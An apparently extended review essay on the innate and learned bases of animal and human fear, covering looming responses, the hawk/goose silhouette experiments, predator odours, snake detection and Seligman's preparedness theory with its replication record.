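An innate response can fade quickly when nothing bad follows. In Lee and colleagues' recordings, many neurons deep in the colliculus fired at the first disc but hardly at all at later ones. They had recovered less than half of their response after two minutes and all of it after about an hour. The loss was specific to the disc's location, since a disc only 15° away produced a strong response from the same neuron. This short-term *habituation*, a decline in response to a repeated stimulus, also appeared in mutant mice that lacked the hippocampus and most of the cortex, so it does not require either.

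Later stages of the circuit also adapt. When Wei and colleagues repeatedly stimulated the colliculus with light, the stimulated neurons fired as strongly each time, but the amygdala's response declined and the mice froze for less time.

Defensive responses to looming discs fade at different rates in different experiments. Albrecht, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental analysis of visually evoked defensive behavior identifies age and sex-specific responses*, saw responses fall after one or two exposures and stay low for up to two weeks. Adult females adapted less than males. At two months old, 93% of females still responded to at least one disc on the second day of testing, compared with about half of the males. Han, Suh and Han (2025), in *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning*, found that freezing did not decline substantially over five days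 of exposure, but declined clearly after the seventh set of discs when the sets came two minutes apart. The two teams used different discs and procedures, so neither study gives a general rate at which mice learn to ignore looming.

Mice can also learn to suppress escape through a route that starts in the visual cortex. Fratzl and colleagues had seen activity in the inhibitory connections to the colliculus rise as mice became used to faint discs. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Mederos and colleagues showed how such a change comes about. Mice needed certain higher visual areas of the cortex to learn that the disc was harmless, but no longer needed them once they had learned it. These areas project to the ventral lateral geniculate nucleus, which is part of a faster and older circuit. The change now resided in that nucleus, where neurons had begun to respond more strongly to the disc and so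 held escape back.

In *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025) studied a longer-lasting change. They showed mice repeated series of looming discs on six consecutive days. Afterwards the discs no longer increased freezing or sheltering, and responses remained low three weeks later and in an unfamiliar box. An ordinary learned fear, by contrast, often returns after extinction, either with time or in a new place.

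The fear could still come back. After one session that paired the looming disc with a foot shock, mice froze at the disc again the next day, though they did not run for shelter. The shock alone did not have this effect. The same procedure did not make mice afraid of a dimming disc, so some trace of the original fear apparently made the looming disc easier to fear again.

That trace does not seem to lie mainly in the midbrain. Activity in the colliculus and the periaqueductal gray fell during extinction and, at least in the calcium recordings, mostly did not recover when freezing returned. In the hippocampus, which is important for memory, Conway and colleagues marked the neurons that were active when a mouse first saw the disc. Silencing those neurons had no effect on the original fear. After the shock, however, mice did not freeze while the neurons were silenced, but did freeze 90 seconds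 later when the neurons were active again. The silenced trial always came first, so the order of the trials might have explained the difference, but mice with a different set of neurons silenced froze on both trials.

The paper's title also attributes the extinction itself to the hippocampus, but the evidence for that is weaker. Silencing the marked neurons after extinction did not bring the fear back, though it might have if those neurons had been suppressing it. Other neurons in the hippocampus could still be responsible for extinction, but the intervention demonstrates a role only in the relearned fear.

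Han and colleagues found a similar division when they trained mice to fear a tone by playing it together with looming discs. After five pairings, the mice froze at the tone alone. The researchers then disabled a group of neurons in the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem region that relays pain signals. These neurons respond to looming and stay active for about a minute afterwards. Mice with these neurons disabled froze at the disc as much as other mice did, but they did not learn to fear the tone or the box in which they had heard it.

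The immediate response to looming and the learning that follows it therefore depend on partly different neurons, so a mouse can run from a danger without being able to learn from it. Neurons that are active during a threat also do not necessarily drive the response to it. The parabrachial neurons respond selectively to a threatening disc but make no detectable contribution to the first defence against it.

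Experience can also make mice more cautious. In *Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity*, mice that had received an inescapable foot shock continued to keep a greater distance from threats, escaping early. Three weeks after the shock, neurons in the superior colliculus still fired before these early escapes.

### From discs to real predators

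Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments with a flat disc on a monitor, usually in a bare box and with one strain of laboratory mouse. The disc has no smell, makes no sound and never reaches the mouse. This isolates the visual cue well, but it does not show how much that cue contributes when a mouse can also hear wings, or how often the response saves a mouse's life. Responses also differed between laboratories when Markus Meister's group moved from Harvard to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), although the mice were of the same strain. At Harvard, every mouse fled and none froze, and the control discs had even less effect than at Caltech. Yilmaz and Meister suspected that housing caused the difference, and reported only the Caltech data.

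To match natural conditions more closely, Yang and colleagues calculated how several objects would look as they approached and showed mice the resulting discs. The times in the table follow from the geometry above and the limits of the alert range (10° to 40° in size, growing at 57° to 320° per second).

| Simulated object | *l*/*v* | Time in the alert range | Did mice reach the refuge sooner than with no disc? |
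|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 2 ms | none | No |
| Dragonfly | 5 ms | 0.015 s | No |
| Kite (a bird of prey) | 25 ms | 0.13 s | Yes |
| Owl | 67 ms | 0.18 s | Yes |
| Apple falling from a tree | changes as it accelerates | longer than the dragonfly | No |

The mice did not need to identify birds of prey or insects to tell them apart, because large predators at attack speed happen to produce images in the range that triggers the detector. An animal or machine whose image fell outside that range would not trigger it, however much harm it could do. The apple is a mild example, since Yang and colleagues call it a genuine danger cue, yet the mice moved faster when they saw it but did not hurry to the refuge.

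## Tests of animals and infants that have never met the threat

The mice in the circuit experiments had never seen a looming disc, but they had spent weeks watching cage-mates and human hands come towards them. A deprivation experiment controls this kind of earlier experience. The experimenter raises an animal without the threat, then compares its response to the threat, or a model of it, with its response to a harmless stimulus. The result applies only to the experience that the experimenter withheld, so the details of the rearing matter as much as the test.

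### Rearing and fair controls

*Inexperienced preys know when to flee or to freeze* (Hébert, Versace and Vallortigara, 2019) shows that chicks can run from an expanding overhead shape without ever having seen anything move above them. The chicks hatched in darkness and were housed alone, each with an object hanging at eye level as a substitute companion. On their fourth day, they walked through an arena with a monitor overhead. They sped up when a disc on the monitor grew from 1° to 45° in one second, and the change was measurable by the time the disc spanned about 24°. They did not speed up when a disc shrank at the same rate, or when a disc of constant size darkened to match the growing disc's overall brightness.

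The chicks slowed down when a small disc swept across the screen, which the researchers interpret as a way to avoid a distant predator's notice. This interpretation is less secure, because the darkening disc also slowed them, though more briefly. The chicks had also seen some expansion during rearing, since the image of the hanging object grew whenever they walked towards it, but they had no chance to learn that expansion overhead is dangerous.

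A fair control should be as unfamiliar as the threat and differ from it only in the property being tested. *Recognition of reptile predator scent is innate in an endangered lizard species* (Daniell, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2021) used two controls with pygmy bluetongue lizards, which flick their tongues to sample scents. Water gave the baseline rate of flicking, and a harmless new scent showed how much novelty alone increased it. The lizards flicked more at the scent of a brown snake than at either control, and those born in captivity did so about as often as wild ones. However, all of them kept basking, so they recognized the scent without avoiding it.

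Matched controls are harder to make for whole animals than for scents. The Australian brush-turkey is a convenient subject because its chicks hatch independently of one another, never meet their parents and at first live alone, so experimenters need to do little to isolate them. Göth (2001), in *Innate Predator-Recognition in Australian Brush-Turkey (Alectura lathami, Megapodiidae) Hatchlings*, presented hatchlings with a live cat, a live dog, a moving rubber snake and the silhouette of a bird of prey, and used cardboard boxes in matching colours as controls. A hatchling that fled from the cat but not from the box would be reacting to something other than colour, but that could be only the cat's smell or gait.

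Negative results are also ambiguous. An earlier test of the same species, *Visual recognition of predators by hatchlings of the Australian brush-turkey Alectura lathami* (1999), used both video images and real stimuli and found no significant change in behaviour after any of them. The hatchlings may not recognise predators by sight, but it is also possible that the stimuli were unconvincing or that the birds responded in a way the observers did not score.

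### The hawk and the goose

A famous deprivation result in the study of behaviour is probably wrong, at least as textbooks used to tell it. The German ornithologist Oskar Heinroth had noticed that chickens are more alarmed by short-necked, long-tailed birds overhead than by others. In 1937 Lorenz and Tinbergen tested the idea by pulling cardboard silhouettes along wires above young geese, ducks, turkeys and other birds. The best-known silhouette had its wings nearer to one end, so it looked like a hawk when the short end was in front and like a goose when the long end was. Reversing its direction changed which bird it resembled, but not its size, colour or outline.

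Tinbergen (1948) wrote in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* that any bird or cardboard dummy with a short neck makes many birds flee, "independently of the shape of wings, tail, etc., and of the color". He gave this as an example of a *sign stimulus*, a small part of a situation that sets off an innate response while the animal ignores the rest.

Lorenz, who had worked on the same experiments, reported a narrower effect, in which shape mattered only to the turkeys. He said the other species were alarmed by every model, and that slow movement relative to the model's size seemed to be an important trigger. This disagreement was in print before Tinbergen's 1948 paper. In *Enemy Recognition by the Song Sparrow* (1941), Nice and ter Pelkwyk summarised the experiments as showing that shape mattered less to geese and ducklings than to turkeys, though they added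 that another researcher had found a strong effect of shape in rock ptarmigans.

Later attempts to repeat the result failed. Hirsch, Lindley and Tolman could not reproduce it with Leghorn chickens in 1955, and McNiven could not with ducklings in 1960. In 1961 Wolfgang Schleidt flew models over free-ranging geese, ducks and turkeys. Every shape alarmed the birds, and their alarm faded as he repeated the flights. He then tested five turkeys he had raised in windowless rooms, and again found no sign of a built-in tendency to react more strongly to the hawk.

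Schleidt's explanation was *selective habituation*. A young bird is at first alarmed by almost anything that passes overhead, then stops responding to the shapes it sees often. Geese and ducks fly over a farmyard every day, while hawks rarely do, so the bird stays alarmed by hawks. This account and Tinbergen's predict the same behaviour in birds raised outdoors. They differ only for birds that have never seen anything fly, which is why the windowless rooms were important. Hébert and colleagues note that Tinbergen eventually adopted an explanation based on experience.

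A small innate difference may still exist. *Naive Ducklings Show Different Cardiac Response To Hawk Than To Goose Models* (1980), by Helmut Mueller and Patricia Parker, tested 20 mallard ducklings that had been kept in a brooder and carried to the laboratory in opaque containers. Each duckling saw the hawk and goose silhouettes on consecutive days. In 14 of the 20, heart rate varied more in response to the hawk. A count of 14 or more would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the reported significance (*p* < 0.01) presumably depends on how large the differences were. Moore and Mueller obtained a similar result with chicks in 1982, but the chicks showed no obvious fearful behaviour.

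Habituation cannot easily explain these two results, because the birds had no flying geese to get used to. But a more variable heartbeat is very different from the escape that Tinbergen described, and it could reflect either attention or fear.

Schleidt returned to the subject fifty years after his experiments. In *The hawk/goose story*, Moura-Neto, Schleidt and Shalter (2011) treat selective habituation as the idea of lasting value. They connect it with exposure therapy, in which a person with a phobia repeatedly encounters the feared thing without harm, and with the hawk silhouettes people use to deter songbirds. If the account is right, a silhouette that never moves should stop working once local birds have seen it often enough.

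The two accounts also differ on what is innate. In Tinbergen's, a bird inherits a rough description of a hawk, whereas in Schleidt's it inherits a broad suspicion of things overhead and learns the exceptions from experience.

### Attacks, looming and heights

Movement also matters more than shape for mallard ducklings. In *Innate responses of mallard ducklings towards aerial, aquatic and terrestrial predators* (2012), Dessborn, Englund and colleagues tested ducklings that had never met a predator and had no mother present. Recorded calls of predatory birds made them more vigilant. The sight and smell of a motionless pike, a fish that eats ducklings, had no effect. The ducklings avoided the area around a caged mink but did not respond strongly to it.

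Staged attacks had a much larger effect. When a model goshawk attacked from the air, the ducklings dived and scattered underwater. When a pike attacked, they ran across the surface in different directions. Each response suits the direction of the attack, but the researchers point out that escaping one predator this way may expose a duckling to another. For example, diving to avoid a hawk takes it into the water where pike hunt.

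Looming also alarms primates. William Schiff, James Caviness and James Gibson reported in 1962 that rhesus monkeys, including infants a few months old, sprang back from a shadow that expanded on a screen but not from one that shrank. The shrinking shadow is a good control for novelty and movement. But monkeys a few months old have already seen many things approach, so the result is weaker evidence of an innate response than the experiment with dark-hatched chicks.

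Studies of human infants are harder still to interpret. In the early 1970s several researchers reported that babies only weeks old moved their heads back and raised their arms when a shape loomed. Albert Yonas and colleagues objected in 1977 that the babies might be following the shape's upper edge as it rose, which would tip their heads back even if they felt no fear. The fair control is a shape whose upper edge rises while its size stays the same.

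Researchers made a similar mistake about when fear of heights develops. Gibson and Walk concluded that human infants, like many young animals, avoid a sharp drop as soon as they can be tested. But researchers usually test infants who can already crawl, and these infants have had time to learn. According to *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, infants are not wary of heights when they can first be tested, and the wariness seems to follow experience of moving about. Mothers report that infants who have just begun to crawl will go straight over the edge of a bed. So a fear can depend on experience even if it is useful, appears early and is nearly universal.

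### Predator odours

The clearest evidence that innate and learned fear can depend on different parts of the brain comes from studies of smell. Mice normally fear trimethylthiazoline (TMT), a component of fox odour. *Neural Circuitry for Stress Information of Environmental and Internal Odor Worlds* describes how Kobayakawa and colleagues (2007) tested mice that lacked the dorsal (upper) domain of the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell. These mice did not fear TMT. They could still tell apart odours as similar as pentanal and hexanal, and they could learn to fear TMT when the experimenters paired it with an injection that made them ill.

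The missing part of the olfactory bulb was therefore necessary for the innate fear, but not for detecting the odour or learning about it. In an intact mouse, the fear seems to come from particular input channels, regardless of what else the mouse may know about foxes.

*Immobility responses are induced by photoactivation of single glomerular species* reports that mice stopped moving, but did not show aversion, when light activated the cells carrying one type of odour receptor that responds to the fox odour TMT. Mice without that receptor still showed some immobility in response to TMT, presumably because it activates other receptors too. The apparent fear of foxes therefore consists of at least two responses, immobility and aversion, that an experimenter can separate.

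TMT may also be a poor substitute for a fox. Rodents do not freeze at it consistently, and unlike cat odour, it often fails to make them afraid of the place where they smelled it. *Avoidance and contextual learning induced by a kairomone* reports that some researchers therefore doubt that TMT is a true predator signal, although mice in that study did learn to avoid the part of a box where they had encountered it. *Large-scale forward genetics screening identifies Trpa1 as a chemosensor for predator odor-evoked innate fear behaviors* links innate fear of predator odour to a receptor best known for detecting irritants such as mustard oil, so part of the reaction to TMT may be due to irritation.

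A cue shared by many predators would be more useful to a rodent than the smell of one species. *The olfactory hole-board test in rats* reports that, on a board with urine in its holes, rats avoided the holes that contained puma or mona monkey urine but treated elk urine as neutral. All three smells were presumably new to the rats, so novelty does not explain the difference. But the test used only one carnivore, one omnivore and one herbivore, so it cannot show that diet caused the rats' avoidance.

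The leading candidate for a shared cue is 2-phenylethylamine, which Ferrero and colleagues identified in 2011 as a common component of carnivore urine. It may be a by-product of eating meat. The mouse receptor TAAR4 responds to it, according to *Human Trace Amine-Associated Receptor TAAR5 Can Be Activated by Trimethylamine*. Carnivore urine no longer produced full avoidance after Ferrero and colleagues removed the chemical with an enzyme. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between diet and avoidance, because the rest of the urine stayed much the same.

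Even so, 2-phenylethylamine is an imperfect measure of danger. Tiger, lion and jaguar urine contain a lot of it, while fox, ferret and domestic cat urine contain only moderate amounts, as does human urine, even though foxes, ferrets and cats are the ones likely to eat a mouse. Other chemicals probably add to the signal. *Are single odorous components of a predator sufficient to elicit defensive behaviors in prey species?* notes that mammals generally communicate through mixtures and that chemists have found more than 50 compounds in wolf urine. *The smell of fear*, however, describes a class of proteins that can trigger defence in rats and mice by themselves, including one found on cat fur.

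### Snakes

Before the hawk and goose experiments became famous, researchers were already arguing about whether fear of snakes is inherited. Nice and ter Pelkwyk cited a 1939 study concluding that apes and monkeys probably learn the fear from companions. Their hand-raised song sparrow stretched its neck to look at two garter snakes, one inside its cage, and gave no alarm calls.

The anthropologist Lynne Isbell revived the opposite view. According to her *snake detection theory*, snakes were the first major predators of primates, so natural selection shaped the primate visual system to find them quickly. The theory predicts that a primate's brain will respond specially to snakes even if the animal has never seen one.

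Van Le and colleagues tested this prediction in 2013 by recording from the *pulvinar* of macaques that, according to *Testing the snake-detection hypothesis*, had never had a chance to encounter snakes. The pulvinar is a part of the thalamus that corresponds roughly to the relay between colliculus and amygdala in mice. Some neurons responded faster and more strongly to pictures of snakes than to monkey faces, monkey hands or geometrical shapes. *Monkey Pulvinar Neurons Fire Differentially to Snake Postures* describes later recordings in which the neurons fired more for snakes in a threatening, open-mouthed posture than for snakes in other postures.

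These results fit the theory, but the controls were faces, hands and simple shapes, which differ from a snake in many ways. The comparison does not show how the same neurons would respond to a lizard, a rope or a patterned cloth. The pathway is also uncertain. *The Saliency of Snake Scales and Leopard Rosettes to Infants* (2021) points out that the pulvinar receives dense input from parts of the cortex that analyse complex shapes, so its response to snakes could result from processing in the cortex rather than from a fast, ancient detector.

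A neuron's response does not show that the monkey is afraid, and the behavioural evidence is mixed. The review *Neuronal mechanism of innate rapid processing of threating animacy cue in primates* (2024) reports that monkeys without experience of snakes tend to avoid snake models. But monkeys can also learn the fear by watching others.

If primates have a snake detector, it may respond to the pattern of the scales. *Snake scales, partial exposure, and the Snake Detection Theory* (Van Strien and Isbell, 2017) reports an experiment in which people saw a rapid series of close-up photographs. Electrical activity at the back of the head, recorded 225 to 300 milliseconds after each picture appeared, was larger for snake skin than for lizard skin or bird plumage. This comparison is better matched than snakes against hands, since lizards also have scales. But the participants were old enough to have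 learned about snakes, so the experiment can show only which cue the brain uses, not whether the response is innate.

Infants have had much less opportunity to learn. *Snakes elicit specific neural responses in the human infant brain* reports that snakes evoked larger brain responses than frogs or caterpillars did in infants aged 7 to 10 months who watched flickering pictures of the animals. The researchers argue for an inborn mechanism that detects snakes by their visual features. *Itsy Bitsy Spider…* (2017) reports that infants' pupils widened, a sign of arousal, in response to spiders and snakes.

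The psychologists Vanessa LoBue and Karen Adolph argued in 2019 that infants attend to snakes without fearing them. Brain responses and wider pupils do not contradict this, because interest produces both. Showing fear would require evidence such as an infant withdrawing from a snake but approaching an equally novel and lively animal. The two positions are partly compatible, because infants might inherit a tendency to look at snakes and then learn from other people whether to be afraid.

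Conversation is one possible source of that learning. *From words to worries* (2026) compared how parents and young children in different cultures talk about animals. Both parents and children used more negative language about snakes and spiders, and parents who spoke more negatively about an animal tended to have children who did the same. However, parents' fear of snakes did not significantly predict their children's fear. The correlation in language is also hard to interpret because parents and children influence each other as they talk.

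### Do these cues amount to recognising a predator?

A cue can cover many different dangers and still be very simple to detect. The best example is 2-phenylethylamine, which covers lions, tigers and foxes even though they look and behave differently, perhaps because eating meat leaves the same chemical in all of them. The rat needs only a receptor for that one molecule. Looming is similar. Natural selection has favored responses to properties that go with danger, and most of the generality comes from regularities in the world, with little from the animal's understanding.

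The ducklings responded to the pike only when it attacked, though an animal with a concept of "pike" ought to connect the motionless fish with the attacking one. They may have recognised the still pike and judged it not worth fleeing, much as the lizards detected a snake and kept basking. But the still pike did not make the ducklings more vigilant, so a detector for sudden attack is the simpler explanation.

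Nice and ter Pelkwyk tested which features of a stuffed owl alarmed their sparrow. They had taken the bird from its nest at five days old. They measured its alarm by counting its calls over three minutes. A cardboard owl with painted shading usually drew about 100 calls, roughly as many as the stuffed one. Plain cardboard cut to the same outline drew 16 calls in one test and 1 in another. Covering the painted eyes made little difference, but shading that made a blank card look solid was enough to cause alarm.

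If Y inherited a way of recognizing owls, it was very imprecise. The bird called as many as 127 times at a teddy bear, and 67 times in two minutes at a pewter pitcher. A hawk-shaped model and a plain rectangle both frightened it when they moved fast outside the window, and neither had a distinct effect when they moved slowly. The evidence comes mainly from one bird, and younger hand-raised sparrows ignored the stuffed owl, so an innate response to owls is uncertain even in this species. Nice and ter Pelkwyk suggested that the response might develop late.

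A stronger test would be whether recognition carries over between senses. If an animal that had never met a fox treated the fox's smell, outline and footsteps as signs of the same danger, it would have something closer to the concept of a predator. None of these experiments demonstrated that, but they did show how readily an animal attaches its alarm to something else. The stuffed owl had often stood on a piano in another room. More than four months after last seeing it there, the bird Y entered the room, stared at the empty end of the piano and gave 148 alarm calls in three minutes.

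## Experiments on fears that are learned unusually easily

The song sparrow that gave alarm calls at an empty piano had learned to associate the piano with a stuffed owl it feared. Many psychologists of the early twentieth century would have expected this, because they assumed that an animal could learn to link any cue with any outcome. In this kind of learning, called *conditioning*, an animal comes to respond to a cue because something important, such as food or pain, has followed it. A Macmillan psychology textbook quotes the researcher Gregory Kimble, who wrote in 1956 that responses can be conditioned "to any stimulus that the organism can perceive". Under this assumption, later named the *equipotentiality premise*, all pairings of cue and outcome are about equally easy to learn if the cues are equally noticeable, so an animal's learned fears would depend only on what had happened to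 hurt it.

### Taste, light and two kinds of harm

John Garcia came to doubt the premise while studying the effects of radiation. His rats began to avoid water from the plastic bottles in the radiation chambers, as if they had linked its taste with radiation sickness.

In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) tested this by giving rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a clicking noise at each lick. They then made some rats ill with X-rays or a toxin, and gave others electric shocks. Afterwards they tested the taste separately from the light and noise, offering flavoured water without the light and noise, and plain water with them.

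The rats that had been ill avoided the flavoured water but not the "bright, noisy" water, and the rats that had received shocks did the reverse. The results depended on which cue was paired with which kind of harm. Weak cues or mild punishments can't explain them, because each cue and each punishment led to avoidance in one of the pairings.

This crossed design is persuasive, but the experiment left another explanation open. Illness alone might make a rat wary of distinctive tastes, and shock alone might make it jumpy about lights and noises, even if the rat hasn't learned that the cue predicts the punishment. Testing this requires rats that receive the same cues and punishments at unrelated times. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a retrospective by a researcher whose laboratory did most of the follow-up work, acknowledges that the original experiment lacked important controls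 and describes how later experiments supplied them.

Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalls that some reviewers thought it had too many treatments and others too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste, and found the same pattern: shock made rats avoid a size, and illness made them avoid a taste. Rats can also learn to avoid a taste when the illness comes hours later, a delay that prevents most other kinds of conditioning. Both traits suit an animal that eats many foods, because poison takes time to work and a pellet's size is a poor guide to whether it is toxic.

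### Seligman's definition

Martin Seligman turned such findings into a general theory in 1970. He ranked associations by how much training an animal needs to learn them, according to Simply Psychology's *Biological Preparedness*. An animal may learn a *prepared* association from a single experience, while an *unprepared* one takes repeated pairings. A *contraprepared* association runs against the animal's predispositions, so it learns the association with great difficulty or not at all. The preparedness of a pairing in this sense can be measured, but the proposed evolutionary explanation for it needs separate evidence.

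In *Phobias and Preparedness* (1971, reprinted 2016), Seligman applied the idea to human phobias. Ordinary fear conditioning in the laboratory works with many cues, and the fear fades quickly once the cue stops predicting harm, a process called extinction. Phobias concern a limited set of things, often begin after one experience, and resist both extinction and reasoning. He proposed that they are cases of prepared learning. In a short note on the theory's origins, Seligman (1980) gives an example of such learning from his own life. He ate sauce béarnaise before coming down with stomach flu, and afterward he disliked the sauce even though he knew the flu was to blame.

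A fast-learned fear is not enough to show preparedness, because the cue may simply be easy to notice. Öhman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, set out a stricter test. If *A*(cue, outcome) is the strength of the learning that a pairing produces, then a selective association between snakes and shock requires that

$$A(\text{snake, shock}) > A(\text{flower, shock})$$
$$A(\text{flower, other}) > 0$$
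$$A(\text{snake, other}) \le A(\text{flower, other})$$

Here "other" means a different kind of outcome, such as food. The second condition shows that the subject can learn about flowers, and the third shows that snakes are not better cues for every outcome.

### Monkeys that watched edited films

Rhesus monkeys that grew up in the wild are intensely afraid of snakes, while laboratory-reared monkeys generally are not. Susan Mineka and her colleagues suspected that wild monkeys learn the fear by watching others, since few would survive a cobra's bite and learn from it. They let laboratory-reared monkeys watch wild-reared ones react to snakes. The observers became almost as frightened of snakes as the monkeys they had watched. About eight minutes of watching was enough, and the fear was just as strong three months later.

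It is hard to test with a live demonstration whether monkeys could learn to fear flowers in the same way, because monkeys don't panic at flowers, and observers learn more fear when the monkey they watch is more frightened. For *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) filmed two monkeys panicking at a live snake and a very large toy snake, then edited the film to replace the snake with either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. The monkey on the screen grimaced and retreated at the same moments in both versions, and only the object in front of it differed. Any difference in what the observers learned therefore could not come from how frightened that monkey was.

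The first experiment used 22 laboratory-reared monkeys. One group watched the snake films and the other watched the flower films, over 12 sessions. Each session contained 12 one-minute displays of fear, for a total of 144 minutes per monkey. The films also showed the model calmly reaching over wooden blocks for food.

Before and after the sessions, the researchers placed toy snakes or flowers between the observer and a treat. They timed how long the observer took to reach across and counted signs of distress, such as grimacing or clutching the cage. Neither group was afraid at first. Afterwards, the snake group hesitated and showed distress at the toy snakes, but the flower group reached over the flowers about as quickly as over the blocks.

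The second experiment, with 20 other laboratory-reared monkeys, used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Each group watched the model panic at one toy and stay calm with the other. Monkeys that saw panic at the crocodile became slow to reach over it. Monkeys that saw panic at the rabbit learned to fear neither toy, and were slightly less disturbed by the rabbit than before. Both groups saw the crocodile and the same amount of fear, so the design also rules out the explanation that watching any frightened monkey makes an observer afraid of reptiles.

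A companion experiment used the same two-way design with snakes and flowers. Most of the monkeys that saw panic at snakes learned to fear them, while few of those that saw panic at flowers showed any fear of flowers. Two of the 13 monkeys in the flower-panic group seemed to become afraid of snakes instead, though the monkey they watched had stayed calm around snakes. In a further experiment, monkeys learned to use the filmed flowers as a signal for food about as readily as the filmed snakes. Together, these results meet all three conditions for a selective association.

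### What the films leave open

None of the observer monkeys had seen a real or toy snake, crocodile, flower or rabbit before, so they could not have already learned which were dangerous. The toys did not move, and the flowers were more conspicuous than the snakes, at least to human eyes. These features make the monkey studies the strongest evidence for preparedness.

The main weakness is that every display of panic in the films was originally a reaction to a snake. The psychologist Graham Davey objected in 1995 that monkeys may react differently to different predators, as vervet monkeys do, and that the observer monkeys might have recognised a "snake" reaction that made no sense in front of a flower. They could have learned what the reaction meant from adults in the laboratory. Öhman and Mineka reply that there is no evidence of such a signalling system in rhesus monkeys, and that an inherited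 link between a particular reaction and snakes would itself be a form of evolved preparation. That is fair, but it would be a different kind of preparation, concerning the meaning of a companion's behaviour. The crocodile result doesn't settle the matter, because a monkey might treat a crocodile as something snake-like. Films of monkeys panicking at something unrelated to reptiles would be a better test.

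Davey also cited an experiment in which experience with live insects seemed to make squirrel monkeys more afraid of snakes. Öhman and Mineka question the experiment's methods and its relevance to rhesus monkeys, a different species. They also note that the rhesus monkeys showed no fear of snake-like objects, such as electrical cords, before they watched the films.

The experiments provide little evidence about what the monkeys inherited. Cook and Mineka considered that it might be a stored template of each dangerous animal, or a sensitivity to properties that dangerous animals share, such as sliminess and sudden movement. Their rubber toys were not slimy and did not move suddenly, which counts against those properties but doesn't establish a template. A long, low shape might be enough to make the fear easy to learn. The experiments used only two reptiles and two harmless objects, so they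 cannot show whether the monkeys were prepared to fear predators in general, reptiles, or just one or two shapes. Cook and Mineka suggested testing turtles, which are reptiles but have presumably never hunted monkeys.

### Snake and spider pictures in people

The human experiments are far more numerous but less convincing. Starting in the 1970s, Arne Öhman and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of snakes or spiders, or of harmless things such as flowers and mushrooms. They followed some pictures with an electric shock that was uncomfortable but not painful, and usually measured *skin conductance*, which rises as the palms sweat.

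In a 1975 experiment, volunteers saw a picture paired with either one shock or five, then saw it ten more times without shocks. People kept responding to a snake or spider picture after a single shock, but even five shocks did not produce a lasting response to a picture of something harmless. Volunteers who received shocks at times unrelated to the pictures did not show this effect, so general nervousness alone could not explain it. In later experiments, people learned about both kinds of picture so quickly that their learning rates did not differ, and the evidence for preparedness came from slower extinction of responses to snakes and spiders.

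A 1978 experiment addressed salience, or how strongly a cue attracts attention. For some volunteers, the pictures signaled that they would soon have to press a button, rather than that a shock was coming. Their responses to flowers and mushrooms lasted longer than their responses to snakes and spiders. If snakes were simply more noticeable, they should have had the advantage with both the shock and the button press. Critics replied that the button-press task was a doubtful comparison, because volunteers showed no clear learning about either kind of picture during the eight training trials.

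Öhman and Mineka regard salience as more than a nuisance. People find pictures of snakes and spiders among pictures of flowers faster than the reverse. Natural selection may have made some dangers easy to learn about partly by making them attract attention. If so, an experiment that removed every difference in salience might remove part of the mechanism it was meant to study.

Skin conductance is also a poor measure of fear, because it rises with interest and attention too. A few studies provide better evidence from heart rate. It rose in response to snake and spider pictures that had preceded shocks, as it does in people with animal phobias, but fell in response to harmless pictures, which is typical of attention.

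### How well the human results hold up

In 2018 Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 32 experiments, with 1,887 participants, that tested whether responses to snakes and spiders fade more slowly. Ten experiments found the effect and 22 did not. The reviewers concluded that the evidence does not support preparedness as an explanation of phobias.

In his paper *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, Del Giudice objected to judging the theory by counting positive and negative results. Small studies usually miss small effects, so most results can be negative even when the theory is right. He also reclassified one study as positive and dropped another that had not tested the effect. With six experiments from one paper pooled into a single test, 11 of the 26 results (42%) were positive.

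In his table, all eight usable tests published up to 1981 were positive, and almost all of them came from Öhman and his collaborators. Only three of the 18 later tests were positive.

Selective publication of successes could produce such a pattern, so Del Giudice examined the positive results with a *p-curve*, which shows how their *p*-values are distributed. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05. Significant *p*-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 if there is no real effect, but cluster near zero if there is one, as these did. This suggests that selective publication cannot explain all of the successes, though the p-curve can't show that the early estimates of the effect's size were accurate.

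The studies were probably too small to detect the effect reliably. Del Giudice roughly estimates that preparedness accounts for about 3.5% of the relevant variation in skin conductance, and only 1.2% without the studies from Öhman's group. Detecting the smaller effect four times out of five would take between 100 and 230 participants, depending on how closely each person's responses to different pictures are correlated, but the median study had 54. He thinks the effect may be too weak to explain phobias but is still theoretically important, and he calls for large studies with methods and analyses registered in advance.

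Öhman and Mineka had made a different defence in 2001, arguing that many failed replications used unsuitable procedures or produced hardly any conditioning. Such flaws are a good reason to disregard a particular study, but they do not explain why success became so much rarer after 1981.

Experiments with faces had similar results. *Angry and fearful compared to happy or neutral faces as conditional stimuli* (Ney, O'Donohue and colleagues, 2022) identified 30 studies and combined the results of 18. Angry and fearful faces had a small to moderate advantage in conditioning. However, they also produced larger skin responses before conditioning, and their advantage was clearer over neutral faces than over happy ones. The researchers attribute this difference to neutral faces being less arousing, so part of what looks like preparedness for threat may be a general effect of emotional pictures.

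### Evolution or culture?

People who take part in an experiment have already heard many stories about snakes and seen thousands of flowers without coming to harm. Harmless experience with a cue makes a fear of it harder to learn later, an effect called *latent inhibition*. Either the stories or latent inhibition could make people learn to fear snakes more easily than flowers, even if evolution played no part. The laboratory monkeys had no such experience with either object.

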